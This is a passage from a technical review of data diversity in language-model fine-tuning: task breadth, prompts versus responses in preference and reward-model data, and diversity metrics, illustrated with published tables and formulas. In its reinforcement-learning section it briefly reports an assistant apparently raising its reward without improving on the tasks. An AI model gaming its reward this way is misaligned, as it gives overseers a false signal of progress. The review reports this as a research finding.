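Deb, Zheng and Awadallah (2022), in *Boosting Natural Language Generation from Instructions with Meta-Learning*, compare near and far tasks more directly. They trained BART-base, a small language model, on either 306 text-generation tasks or 916 tasks that also included classification, multiple choice and other formats. All the test tasks involved text generation. Some were of kinds that appeared in training, while the others were summarization and title-writing tasks, which the team excluded from both training sets. The scores below are for ordinary fine-tuning and measure overlap in word pairs, from 0 to 1.

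| Content of the instruction | Familiar kinds, 306 tasks | Familiar kinds, 916 tasks | New kinds, 306 tasks | New kinds, 916 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 0.100 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| Long description | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.110 | 0.114 |
| One worked example | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| Long description and example | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.124 | 0.130 |

With a worked example in the prompt, the larger set raised the score by 11% on new kinds of task and by 1% on familiar kinds. The Flan Collection shows the same pattern. But when the instruction was only a short description, the larger set sharply lowered the score on new kinds of task. A model trained on both classification and writing text probably needs to be told more clearly which to do than one trained only to write text, which will write text by default. Deb and colleagues used up to 100 examples per task,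 so the larger set also had about three times as many examples, and the comparison does not separate the effect of task breadth from that of dataset size.

In an early experiment, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning reduced performance on held-out tasks for models with eight billion parameters or fewer. They suggested that learning around 40 tasks might fill a small model's capacity. This is hard to believe given the results in The Flan Collection, where T5-Base, with only about a quarter of a billion parameters, was still improving on MMLU at 1,836 tasks. The base models and tests differ, so the comparison is not conclusive, but too little variety in the 40 tasks seems at least as plausible an explanation as too many tasks.

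### Tasks are not equal units

Longpre and colleagues note that plotting performance against the number of tasks assumes all tasks are equally valuable. They caution against expecting further gains beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to the tasks' diversity and quality. The total number of tasks is also uncertain, since their paper gives it as both 1,836 and 1,873.

They tested the value of different tasks by giving six sources equal weight in training and then leaving out one source at a time.

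| Training mixture | Held-in tasks | Step-by-step reasoning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sources | 64.9 | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| Without the FLAN datasets of 2021 | 55.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 |
| Without T0-SF (a further public collection) | 63.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Without *Super-NaturalInstructions* | 65.9 | 42.2 | 46.8 |
| Without step-by-step reasoning data | 65.6 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Without program synthesis | 66.9 | 42.3 | 46.8 |
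| Without dialogue | 65.4 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

By the team's count, *Super-NaturalInstructions* supplied 1,556 tasks and the FLAN datasets 62. Removing *Super-NaturalInstructions* lowered the MMLU score by half a point, and removing the FLAN datasets lowered it by 1.6 points. The half-point drop may well be noise, but there is no sign that the source with 25 times as many tasks contributed more. Removing the reasoning data, which has far fewer tasks than the large collections, lowered reasoning scores by 12 points but barely changed MMLU. This looks like a coverage gap, since the remaining tasks did not make up for the missing reasoning data.

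Whole collections show the same mismatch. A three-billion-parameter T5 scored 41.4 on MMLU after training on the 2021 FLAN data and 35.6 after training on *Super-NaturalInstructions* alone, both without worked examples in the prompt. To explain the gap, Longpre's team cites the developers of OPT-IML, a competing collection, who point to the unusual input format and instruction design of *Super-NaturalInstructions*. A collection of a thousand tasks may be less diverse than it appears if they all share one format.

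Two ablations in the same work tested kinds of variety that require no new data source. The first concerned input inversion, which reverses a task so that, for example, the model receives an answer and must write the question. Removing these inverted tasks lowered MMLU performance from 50.3 to 41.7 but left the held-in score at 73.8. The second ablation removed prompts that contain worked examples, which lowered MMLU performance from 50.3 to 47.3 even when the test prompts contained none. Varying the form of the prompt therefore helped too, though less than new tasks did.

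### Varied questions or more questions

All these studies used academic tasks, which differ from the open-ended questions people ask an assistant. *LIMA* tested such questions in a smaller experiment. It fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on different sets of 2,000 examples, sampled five answers to each test prompt and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on Stack Exchange questions, which range from physics to cooking, led to significantly higher grades than training on wikiHow's how-to questions. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised grades by 0.5 points. Increasing the amount of filtered data up to sixteenfold did not clearly improve them.

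Every example in that last test had a new prompt, so the plateau reflects adding prompts of the same kinds rather than repeating one prompt. Stack Exchange has about 174 usable sites, so 2,000 examples average roughly eleven per site. The smallest dataset may already have covered most of the subjects, in which case the larger ones mostly added more examples on each. If so, the plateau resembles the limit of 64 examples per task in *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

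The comparison between the two websites is weaker evidence because wikiHow has a different kind of answer as well as a narrower range of questions. In the project's main dataset, wikiHow prompts average 12 tokens and answers 1,811, while Stack Exchange prompts average 118 tokens and answers about 525. The grading instructions also reserve the top mark for answers with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. This may have favoured wikiHow, so the true advantage of Stack Exchange could be larger than the difference in grades.

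The plateau could be an artifact of the grading. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by current standards, and scores would level off if it could not tell a good answer from a slightly better one. The experiment also used one small model and 300 test prompts, 230 of which the researchers wrote.

### Millions of instruction templates

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) generated instruction data at the scale of pretraining in *FineInstructions*. They converted about 18 million questions and requests from real users into templates with blanks, such as one that asks for a comparison of two unnamed things. An embedding model matched each web document to suitable templates. A small language model then filled in the blanks from the document and assembled an answer, at least 80% of which had to be copied from the document. A judge model scored each pair of instruction and answer from 1 to 5, and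 the team discarded pairs that scored below 4. They produced about 1.08 billion instructions from one web corpus, using 4.3 million of the templates.

The team then trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 300 billion tokens. All the models used the same corpus, either in its original form or in one of several converted versions. Language models graded all the tests.

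| Training text | MixEval (%) | MixEval-Hard (%) | MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | How often judges preferred FineInstructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6 |
| Rephrased documents | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1 |
| Generated questions and answers | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1 |
| Nemotron-CC's mixture of conversions | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9 |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | – |

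The row for generated questions and answers comes closest to a test of diversity, because that method also turns documents into questions but aims at a narrower set of formats. FineInstructions beat it by about six points on MixEval. Patel and colleagues hypothesize that variety is the reason. However, their questions also came from real users, made sense without the source document and went through a judge, and the judging step improved results overall. Running the same pipeline with 10,000 templates instead of millions would isolate the effect of variety, but they did not report such a run.

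In their data, the number of distinct templates in use grew much more slowly than the number of documents. It followed the formula 16,891 × d^0.24, where d is the number of documents, so doubling the number of templates takes about eighteen times as many documents. The templates also aren't all different tasks. The pipeline made one from each user query, so two people asking about the effects of two illnesses could produce nearly the same template. About half of the billion instructions came from a single source, a collection of search-engine questions that had supplied only 14% of the original queries.

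### Sixteen prompts in place of 17,000

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, went to the opposite extreme and asked how few prompts a model needs. On-policy distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model on text that the student writes itself. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher gives its own probability for the next token at every point in that answer. For a token y, the training signal is

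log π_T(y | s) − log π_θ(y | s)

where π_T is the teacher's probability, π_θ is the student's, and s is the state: the prompt plus the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.6 and training makes that token less likely in that state. SFT also has a target for every token, but its answers are fixed in advance. Here the teacher corrects the mistakes that the student currently makes.

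The main experiments used a student with 1.5 billion parameters, a teacher of the same size with further training in mathematics, and a dataset of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Every run had the same budget of 300 updates of 64 answers, or 19,200 answers in total, which is an unusually strict match. The student therefore wrote about one answer per problem when trained on the full dataset and 1,200 per problem when trained on only 16 problems.

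To explain the results, the team measured state coverage. They sampled states from the full-data run, represented each one by the teacher's internal activations at its last token, and used k-means to sort them into 200 clusters. The state coverage of a smaller set of prompts is the share of these clusters that the student's answers reach during training. For the larger sets, the team grouped the problems by embedding and took one problem from each group. As a control, they drew 16 problems from a single group.

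| Training prompts | State coverage after 300 updates | Average accuracy on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 59.1 |
| 1 | 71.5% | 66.9 |
| 4, from different groups | 79.8% | about 70 |
| 16, from one group | about 77% | 69.9 |
| 16, from different groups | 98.9% | 70.9 |
| All 17,000 or so | 100% | 70.8 |

Sixteen varied problems matched the full dataset, and four varied problems did about as well as 16 similar ones. Going from one problem to 16 similar ones raised accuracy by three points and coverage by about five percentage points. Making the 16 problems varied raised coverage by another 22 percentage points but accuracy by only one point. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure counts every group equally, regardless of how often the student visits it or how much the teacher still has to correct there. The groups reached last may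 matter least. The one-point difference could also be partly chance, since the error bars for coverage reflect resampling of answers within a run, not repeated training.

With 500 groups in place of 200, one problem covers 56.4% and sixteen cover 90.4%, but the order of the settings stays the same.

A tiny set of problems can be enough here for several reasons. An answer of several thousand tokens contains several thousand states, and the teacher supplies a target at each one. A single problem can also lead the student through algebra, checks, wrong turns and restarts that recur in other problems. Training on a problem that the student never solved in 300 updates helped about as much as training on one it nearly always solved, so the student does not have to solve a problem to learn from it. The student and teacher also come from the same model family, so there may be relatively little to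 transfer.

The student's learning speed is another factor. With each update, the student closes a smaller fraction of the remaining gap to the teacher, and this slowdown looks about the same with one problem as with 17,000. New problems provide corrections faster than the student can learn from them.

Fu and colleagues found that the prompts barely needed to contain mathematics. In one run, they replaced the math problems with an empty user turn followed by the marker that opens the model's reasoning. In another, they used general conversations from WildChat, of which a rough filter classed 0.17% as mathematical. Both runs scored within about a point of training on the real problems. The variety that matters in this method is therefore in the text the student writes, and the prompt is only one way to produce it, so the 16-prompt result is poor evidence that 16 prompts can represent what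 users ask for.

It also covers a limited range of tasks and a short period of training. When the team trained one student under separate teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following, training on 16 varied prompts per domain gave an average of 52.9, against 52.8 for the full data and 50.1 for one prompt per domain. Every run included all three domains, so this does not test whether one of them could be left out. The comparisons with 16 prompts stop at 300 updates. In a related experiment that continued to 1,000 updates, full-data training rose to 72.1 while training on one problem stayed at about 68, so a larger dataset may help more in longer runs.

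The result is least likely to carry over to methods that judge each answer only as a whole. Fu and colleagues also trained the same student on a single problem by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Once nearly all the student's answers were correct, nearly all earned the same reward, and the student had little left to learn from. Over 1,000 updates on that problem, distillation improved accuracy more than twice as much as reinforcement learning did. A preference pair likewise gives only one judgment about two whole answers, so preference data probably needs many more prompts than distillation does.

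## Splitting a fixed labelling budget between prompts and responses

Hou and colleagues gained more from extra prompts, while *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* found more benefit in collecting more answers to fewer prompts. A third study from 2024, by Lambert and colleagues, also favours new prompts. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the extra answers in *Scaling Data Diversity* gave the model better answers to imitate, which doesn't help a reward model.

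### More questions for a reward model

Hou and colleagues compared reward models trained on 5 solutions to each of 11,000 mathematics questions with models trained on the same total number of solutions, 40 to each of 1,375 questions. They also tested larger datasets of both kinds, up to 40 solutions to every question. At equal dataset sizes, the models trained on more questions consistently picked better solutions from both 4 and 64 candidates, with a larger lead at 64. Adding more solutions per question also helped, but less. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

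The right-or-wrong labels may have added to this advantage, because the reward model learns to predict them for one solution at a time. Correct solutions to a question normally reach the same final answer, so a model trained on forty of them can reduce its training error by memorizing that answer, which doesn't help with other questions. This explanation is a guess, since the experiment measured only the effect. The test problems were also mathematics, so the result applies to adding questions within one domain and is little evidence about adding new domains.

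### More answers to each conversation

*Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* used HH-RLHF, a collection of Anthropic conversations in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. The study added two more answers to each prompt, written by the early language models Curie and Alpaca. A public reward model then ranked all four answers, replacing the human rankings, so an "annotation" in this study is one answer scored by a model.

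They fine-tuned two models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, with two methods. One was SFT on the top-ranked answer alone. The other, preference ranking optimization (PRO), uses the whole ranking. With answers numbered from best to worst, its main term is

loss = −Σₖ log( exp(sₖ) / Σᵢ₌ₖ…ₙ exp(sᵢ) ), for k = 1 to n − 1

where s is the log-probability that the model gives to an answer, rescaled according to the gaps between the reward scores. The model first has to favour the best of four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. With only two answers and no rescaling, this is the Bradley-Terry loss again. PRO also adds an SFT term for the best answer.

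A second reward model scored the results. These are the scores for LLaMA-7B with PRO:

| Answers per prompt | 12,000 prompts | 16,000 prompts | 24,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.53 | 54.68 | 55.16 |
| 3 | 56.58 | 55.89 | 56.26 |
| 4 | 57.50 | 56.42 | 57.26 |

Three of these cells use 48,000 answers. Two answers to each of 24,000 prompts scored 55.16, three answers to 16,000 scored 55.89, and four answers to 12,000 scored 57.50. The team trained LLaMA only once per cell, and chance can apparently move a score by about a point, since 16,000 prompts did worse than either 12,000 or 24,000 in the bottom row. But four answers beat two at an equal budget in all twelve comparisons, by 1.25 to 2.43 points. These comparisons cover both models, both methods and a second budget of 6,000 answers. In direct comparisons of the LLaMA models' outputs, GPT-4 also judged the models trained on longer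 rankings to be better.

One comparison in the study counts against the explanation that four answers per prompt work better than two because they produce more pairs. Two answers make one pair and four make six, so a budget of 48,000 answers gives 24,000 pairs when spread over 24,000 prompts, but 72,000 pairs when spread over 12,000. Yet LLaMA trained with PRO scored 55.35 after training on only 3,000 prompts with four answers each, which make 18,000 pairs, and 55.16 after training on 24,000 prompts with two. The smaller dataset, which has a quarter as many answers, also did better in every other setting.

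The SFT runs suggest a better explanation, which is that ranking more answers per prompt gives the model a better one to imitate. LLaMA scored 56.14 after SFT on 3,000 answers that were each the best of four, and 54.63 on 24,000 that were each the better of two. SFT uses only the top-ranked answer, so the extra answers can only have helped here by improving that one. If answer quality followed a normal distribution, the better of two random answers would average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four 1.03.

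The size of this benefit is less certain than its direction. The reward model that ranked the training answers and the one that scored the results both come from OpenAssistant, and they probably favour some of the same qualities in answers. Picking the answer that the first model ranks best of four would then raise the second model's score, even if people noticed no improvement. GPT-4's judgements agree with the result, which makes this less worrying.

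### A formula for prompt diversity

The same team suspected that the number of prompts was a poor measure of their variety, and proposed

d = r × mᵖ

where m is the number of prompts and r is the share of distinct two-token sequences among all the two-token sequences in the data. If "how do" appears 500 times, it counts once in the numerator and 500 times in the denominator. The exponent p, which the team set to 0.5, makes each additional prompt count for less. A random set of 12,000 prompts had a d of 18.86. The square root of 12,000 is 109.5, so about 17% of its two-token sequences were distinct.

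They then drew datasets of eight sizes, from 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, with two, three or four answers per prompt, and fitted a straight line to predict the reward score from d. For OPT-1.3B with PRO, the mean squared error was 0.000028, compared with 0.00012 for a line based on the number of prompts. If those errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was about 0.5 points on the scale of the table above using d, and about 1.1 points using the number of prompts.

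Part of that improvement must come from the exponent. Scores rise quickly at first and then flatten, as √m does, so a line based on √m might have fitted about as well without any information about the text. The team also tried to raise d directly by adding 6,000 prompts to an existing 6,000, choosing new ones that overlapped little with those already there. This raised d from 18.86 to 19.75. Across six comparisons, scores were on average 0.25 points higher than when prompts were added at random, though one score was lower. This was a weak test of the formula because the share of distinct sequences rose only from about 17% to 18%.

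### New prompts and new pairs in Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues tested two ways of enlarging a DPO dataset. Adding unique prompts improved the model on several benchmarks. Re-pairing the existing answers to 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts to make up to 383,000 pairs left the average score about the same. Scores fell slightly on DROP (a reading test), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AlpacaEval (in which a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests).

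The original and re-paired datasets use the same 256,000 rated answers, so this was not a trade between prompts and labels. The extra pairs needed no new labelling, but they still weren't worth the training time.

The re-pairing may even have made the data worse. The team usually takes the highest-rated answer to a prompt as the preferred one and picks the rejected one at random from the lower-rated answers. If the 64,000-pair dataset followed that rule, every preferred answer in it was the best of four. In the full set of six pairs per prompt, the best answer is preferred in three pairs, the second best in two and the third best in one, so a preferred answer is on average only as good as the better of two random answers. Re-pairing would then have lowered the quality of the answers the model learned to favour, whereas the HH-RLHF experiments raised it.

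Lambert and colleagues also tested whether prompts should be new to the model. They compared 100,000 prompts already used in SFT with prompts from the same source datasets that had been left out of SFT. The unused prompts did slightly better, presumably because they were new, since the kinds of prompt were probably similar. With WildChat conversations, the result was the opposite. Adding only those already used in SFT gave an average of 62.27, and including unused ones as well lowered it to 61.55. The final data for the 70-billion-parameter model included about 83,000 unused WildChat prompts, while the data for the 8-billion-parameter model left them out. Reuse seems to matter little, and the best mixtures combined used and unused prompts.

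### Why the three studies disagree

| | Mathematics questions | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback re-pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the team trained | Reward model | Assistant, by SFT or PRO | Assistant, by DPO |
| Source of the extra material | New solutions | New answers from two other models | New pairs of old answers |
| Source of the labels | Known right answers | Reward model | Language model |
| Test | Picking solutions to new problems | Reward model, GPT-4 | Broad set of benchmarks |
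| What helped more | Questions | Answers | New prompts |

The quality of the preferred answer is the explanation with the best experimental support. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied it while keeping the number of prompts and pairs constant. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they had a reward model grade several answers and assigned five to tiers from worst to best. When the rejected answer was always the worst one, raising the preferred answer from the "low" tier to the best increased the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred answer was always the best one, the choice of rejected answer mattered much less, with win rates between 33.6% and 36.5%. GSM8K scores moved by only about two points across all these runs, so the benefit was mostly in open-ended conversation.

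Pan and colleagues also derive this asymmetry. If the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt are drawn independently, the model that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

where π_w and π_l are the probabilities of answer y among the preferred and the rejected answers. Suppose β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the starting model, so that π_l equals π₀. The two cancel, leaving π = π_w, and the trained model simply reproduces the preferred answers. More candidates per prompt then help because the best of them is likely to be better.

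Experiments have therefore shown that preferred answers matter in DPO. This may also explain the HH-RLHF scores and the contrast with mathematics. Both explanations are inferences, though the SFT runs strongly support the first. A reward model does not imitate answers, so a better top-ranked answer does not help it. It needs to learn what separates good answers from bad ones on questions it hasn't seen, and labels on the same question are partly redundant, as the effective sample size reflects.

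Differences in breadth may have contributed. HH-RLHF's test prompts come from the same four subsets as its training prompts, so extra prompts could add little coverage. Tülu 3's benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and safety, so a new prompt is more likely to be useful. Nobody varied breadth separately in these experiments, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics data was also narrow and more questions still gave better results.

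Answers from Curie and Alpaca may also have helped by adding contrast that the original HH-RLHF pairs lacked, but this was probably a minor factor. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared the embeddings of paired answers and found that those in HH-RLHF were much more alike than those in UltraFeedback. But when Shen and colleagues trained reward models only on dissimilar pairs, the benefit was clear only at 350 million parameters. Models with a billion or more did about as well on a random sample of the same size, and the models in the HH-RLHF experiments had 1.3 and 7 billion. Because the test used reward models, it doesn't rule out a larger effect on assistants.

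### Later experiments with preference data

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds that repeating prompts is a poor way to enlarge a DPO dataset. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that, for the Ling models, diverse, unique prompts worked better than repeated prompts with varied responses. This is close to an independent replication of the Tülu 3 result on a different family of models.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) is a much smaller replication in which a language model wrote sonnets. DPO with one pair for each of 65 unseen prompts improved a text-overlap score by 0.28 points over SFT. Five pairs per prompt (325 in all) brought no improvement at any point in training. The extra pairs differed only in their rejected continuations, the part of a pair that mattered least in the experiments by Pan and colleagues. With only 65 prompts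 and such a small gain, the result is suggestive at best.

New answers can still help when they add better candidates, but the benefit shrinks quickly if they all come from one model. *DCRM* (2025), which studies how to choose good answer pairs, raised the number of candidates per prompt from five to eight when fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.41% to 23.35%, compared with 12.57% before fine-tuning. The proposed reason for the small gain is that a single model's answers can vary only so much. The HH-RLHF experiments drew their additional answers from two other models, which may be why going from two to four answers still helped.

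Whether more responses per prompt help can also depend on the measure. *HPS* (2025), which introduces a method for learning from hard-to-reject answers, trained with 5, 20, 50 and 100 responses per prompt. The reward scores of the model's outputs stayed roughly constant, but a measure of the margin between preferred and rejected answers improved greatly. A larger margin shows that the model fits the rankings better, but users would probably see little benefit if its outputs get no higher reward.

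The benefit of adding unique prompts is also limited. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later open model from the Allen Institute for AI, found that DPO performance did not rise steadily with more data. The team fixed a data budget, optimized the mix of prompts within it, and tuned the dataset's size like any other training setting. The gains from unique prompts in Tülu 3 were measured over one range of dataset sizes, so a team that extrapolates beyond that range could pay for data that makes its model worse.

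There is less evidence on reward models, partly because many experiments vary only the number of prompts or only the number of responses. *Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), for example, trains reward predictors on 800 prompts with between 2 and 512 labelled answers each, so it can show how much adding answers helps but not whether adding prompts would help more. The mathematics experiment by Hou and colleagues remains the most direct comparison for reward models.

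### Prompts and samples in reinforcement learning

The trade-off between prompts and responses changes once a reward model exists and the assistant trains against it, because each new answer then requires computing time instead of a label. Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts for this stage. Performance on most reasoning tests improved rapidly at first and then levelled off, while the reward kept rising. The assistant was apparently getting better at earning reward without getting much better at the tasks, and more prompts cannot fix a reward model's mistakes. Training also got longer as the number of prompts grew, so the plateau may partly reflect the longer training.

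More answers per prompt had limited value here too. The average over five benchmarks was 50.7 before reinforcement learning. With a nine-billion-parameter reward model, it reached 52.3 with four answers per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, it reached 53.5 with four and 53.6 with sixteen. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, sixteen answers did significantly worse than fewer. Hou and colleagues recommend as many varied examples as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of good prompts for the assistant, with four to eight answers each.

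Larger computing budgets can justify far more answers per problem when a program checks them. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) treated the total number of sampled answers as the product of problems per batch, answers per problem and number of updates. The best number of answers per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of runs, 512 was best, although the team tested up to 2,048. The number of problems per batch mattered much less.

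Sampling many answers per problem can be worthwhile because the training method compares each answer's reward with the average for that problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every answer fails. If a model solves a problem once in 64 attempts, eight answers will all fail 88% of the time, whereas 128 answers will all fail only 13% of the time. Preference labels don't have this limitation, because even two bad answers can be ranked. Cheng and colleagues trained on fixed sets of about 5,000 or 6,000 problems, and a smaller batch only meant using fewer of them in each update. Their result is about how to sample from a given set of prompts and doesn't show how many prompts to collect.

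Theory gives a reason to keep the set of prompts large. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the gap between the average score on n sampled prompts, with K answers each, and the true average over all prompts. The sampling part of the bound is proportional to

1/√n + 1/√(nK)

For 40,000 answers, this limit is 0.012 with 20,000 prompts and two answers each, and 0.037 with 1,000 prompts and forty answers each. Unlimited answers to the 1,000 prompts would only reduce it to 0.032. The formula gives an upper limit on how misleading the training score can be, but doesn't predict how good the model will become. It also leaves out the benefit of finding a rare correct answer, so it doesn't contradict the results of Cheng and colleagues.

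A separate part of the bound covers errors in the reward model. It grows with the mismatch between the prompts in the training data and those in use. Collecting more answers to the same prompts, or more prompts from the same source, will not reduce that mismatch.

### When prompts and answers have different prices

Equal numbers of labels rarely take the same amount of work to collect. A person may need up to five comparisons to rank four answers, but only one to rank two. Ranking four answers to each of 12,000 prompts could therefore take 60,000 comparisons, against 24,000 for two answers to each of 24,000 prompts. The HH-RLHF study avoided this extra work by using a reward model to rank the answers, but a team using human labellers would have to pay for it.

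Under the sampling bound from Tang and colleagues, if a new prompt costs c times as much as another answer, the best number of answers per prompt is c^(2/3). This gives one answer per prompt when the costs are equal and four when a prompt costs eight times as much. The exact exponent depends on the bound, which may be loose, but under most assumptions the best number of answers per prompt should rise as prompts get more expensive.

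Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and model-generated preference data at equal dollar budgets. Synthetic data gave high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data matched it on general helpfulness only at budgets about a hundred times larger, and did not match it on summarization at any budget they tried. One widely used source of human preferences also did substantially worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the domain. For a team with a few hundred dollars, the source of the labels may matter more than how the team splits them between prompts and responses.

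## Diversity metrics and how well they predict performance

Training on every candidate dataset to find the best one is slow, so a quick score that predicted the trained model's performance would be useful. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning a model on 10,000 examples took about an hour on eight GPUs, while computing the paper's diversity metric from existing embeddings took ten seconds on one GPU. But diversity metrics measure different things, and two of them can rank the same datasets in opposite orders.

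### The main metrics

The simplest metrics count words. The type-token ratio is the number of distinct tokens in a text divided by the total number, so "the cat saw the dog" scores 4/5. Yang and colleagues compute it on 30 random tokens from each example and average the results. The n-gram formula tested on HH-RLHF is similar but counts repetition across the whole dataset.

Most newer metrics use embeddings. Let d(i, j) be the cosine distance between examples i and j, which is 0 when their embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For n examples,

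mean pairwise distance = Σᵢ≠ⱼ d(i, j) / (n(n − 1))

nearest-neighbour distance = (1/n) · Σᵢ minⱼ≠ᵢ d(i, j)

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between two randomly chosen examples. Nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance between an example and the one most like it. A dataset of 5,000 near-identical cooking questions and 5,000 near-identical tax questions has a high mean pairwise distance, because about half of all pairs contain one of each, but its nearest-neighbour distance is close to zero.

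Facility location measures how well a subset A represents the pool V that it came from:

facility location = Σ_(v in V) max_(a in A) sim(a, v)

The facility location score adds up each pool example's similarity to the closest example in the subset. *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines it this way, so a higher score is better. Yang and colleagues print the formula with the smallest distance in place of the largest similarity, which would make a lower score better. But their tables must contain similarities, because a single example copied 10,000 times has the lowest score and random samples of the pool have some of the highest. Higher scores therefore mean better coverage in the results below.

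Cluster entropy measures how evenly a dataset is spread. If pₖ is the share of examples in cluster k,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose the prompts split 70/10/10/10 over four clusters. With natural logarithms, the largest cluster contributes −0.7 × log 0.7 = 0.25 and each of the others contributes −0.1 × log 0.1 = 0.23, for an entropy of 0.94. Raising e to that power gives the effective number of clusters, about 2.6. An even split has an entropy of 1.39 and an effective number of 4.

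If 10,000 prompts are split evenly over the four clusters and we replace each cluster's prompts with 2,500 copies of one of them, the entropy is still 1.39 and the effective number is still 4, although only four distinct prompts remain. Both metrics depend only on each cluster's share of the prompts, so they don't measure variety within a cluster.

The log-determinant distance starts from a matrix L of similarities between every pair of examples. The determinant of this matrix is largest when all the examples point in different directions, and zero when two are identical. For two examples with similarity s, it is 1 − s². Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets*, compare it with the determinant of a matrix R for random points on a sphere, which stand for a maximally diverse dataset:

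LDD = (1/n) · log( det R / det L )

If two reference points have a similarity of 0, two examples with a similarity of 0.9 have an LDD of 0.83, and two identical examples have an infinite LDD. A smaller LDD means more diversity, but Yang and colleagues tabulate the metric with the opposite sign, so higher values mean more diversity.

*The Vendi Score* (2022) divides the similarity matrix by n and uses its eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1 and describe how the variation is spread over independent directions:

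Vendi Score = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ )

This is the formula for the effective number of clusters with eigenvalues in place of cluster shares, so it needs no clustering. It gives 1 for any number of identical examples, n for n unrelated ones, and 1.22 for two examples with a similarity of 0.9. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to other orders, which give more or less weight to rare kinds of example. Yang and colleagues use order 0.5, which gives rare kinds more weight and raises the score for the same two examples to 1.44.

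Another way to measure diversity is to tag examples instead of comparing embeddings of whole examples. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT label the intentions in each query, which produced more than 100,000 distinct tags. They dropped tags that occurred fewer than 20 times and merged spelling variants and near-synonyms, which left 6,587. They then combined tags that almost always occurred together. Their measure of diversity is the share of all tags that appear at least once in a dataset. Because one prompt is enough to cover a tag, the measure doesn't reflect how evenly prompts are spread across tags.

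### What copying does to each score

Yang and colleagues built some of their datasets by copying a small number of distinct examples until they had 10,000. These are the average scores with LLaMA-3-8B embeddings:

| Metric | 10,000 distinct | 5,000 distinct, 2 copies each | 100 distinct, 100 copies each | 1 distinct, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.887 |
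| Mean pairwise distance | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.606 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Facility location, per pool example | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Cluster entropy, in bits | 9.80 | 9.72 | 6.50 | 0 |
| Log-determinant, higher is more diverse | −13,800 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| Vendi Score of order 0.5, rescaled | 1,610 | 992 | 50 | 1.1 |

The published Vendi Scores run into the millions, which is impossible for 10,000 examples. Dividing them by 10,000 gives sensible values, so the published figures are probably missing this division. This doesn't affect the correlations, because all the datasets are the same size.

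The type-token ratio is highest for a single example copied 10,000 times, because it never compares one example with another. The mean pairwise distance is about the same for 100 distinct examples copied 100 times each as for 10,000 distinct examples, because only about 1% of the pairs in the copied set are identical. The nearest-neighbour distance and the log-determinant are too sensitive to duplicates. One extra copy of each example pushes them to their limit, so they cannot distinguish 5,000 distinct examples from 100. Facility location, cluster entropy and the Vendi Score fall more gradually as duplication increases.

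### Eleven metrics on 53 datasets

Yang and colleagues drew their datasets from a pool of about 396,000 conversations from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM. Every dataset had 10,000 examples. Some were random samples or copies, and others came from selection methods that favour different kinds of diversity. They also sampled individual sources, including two from outside the pool, Alpaca and Dolly. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B on 25, then added each model's standardized scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

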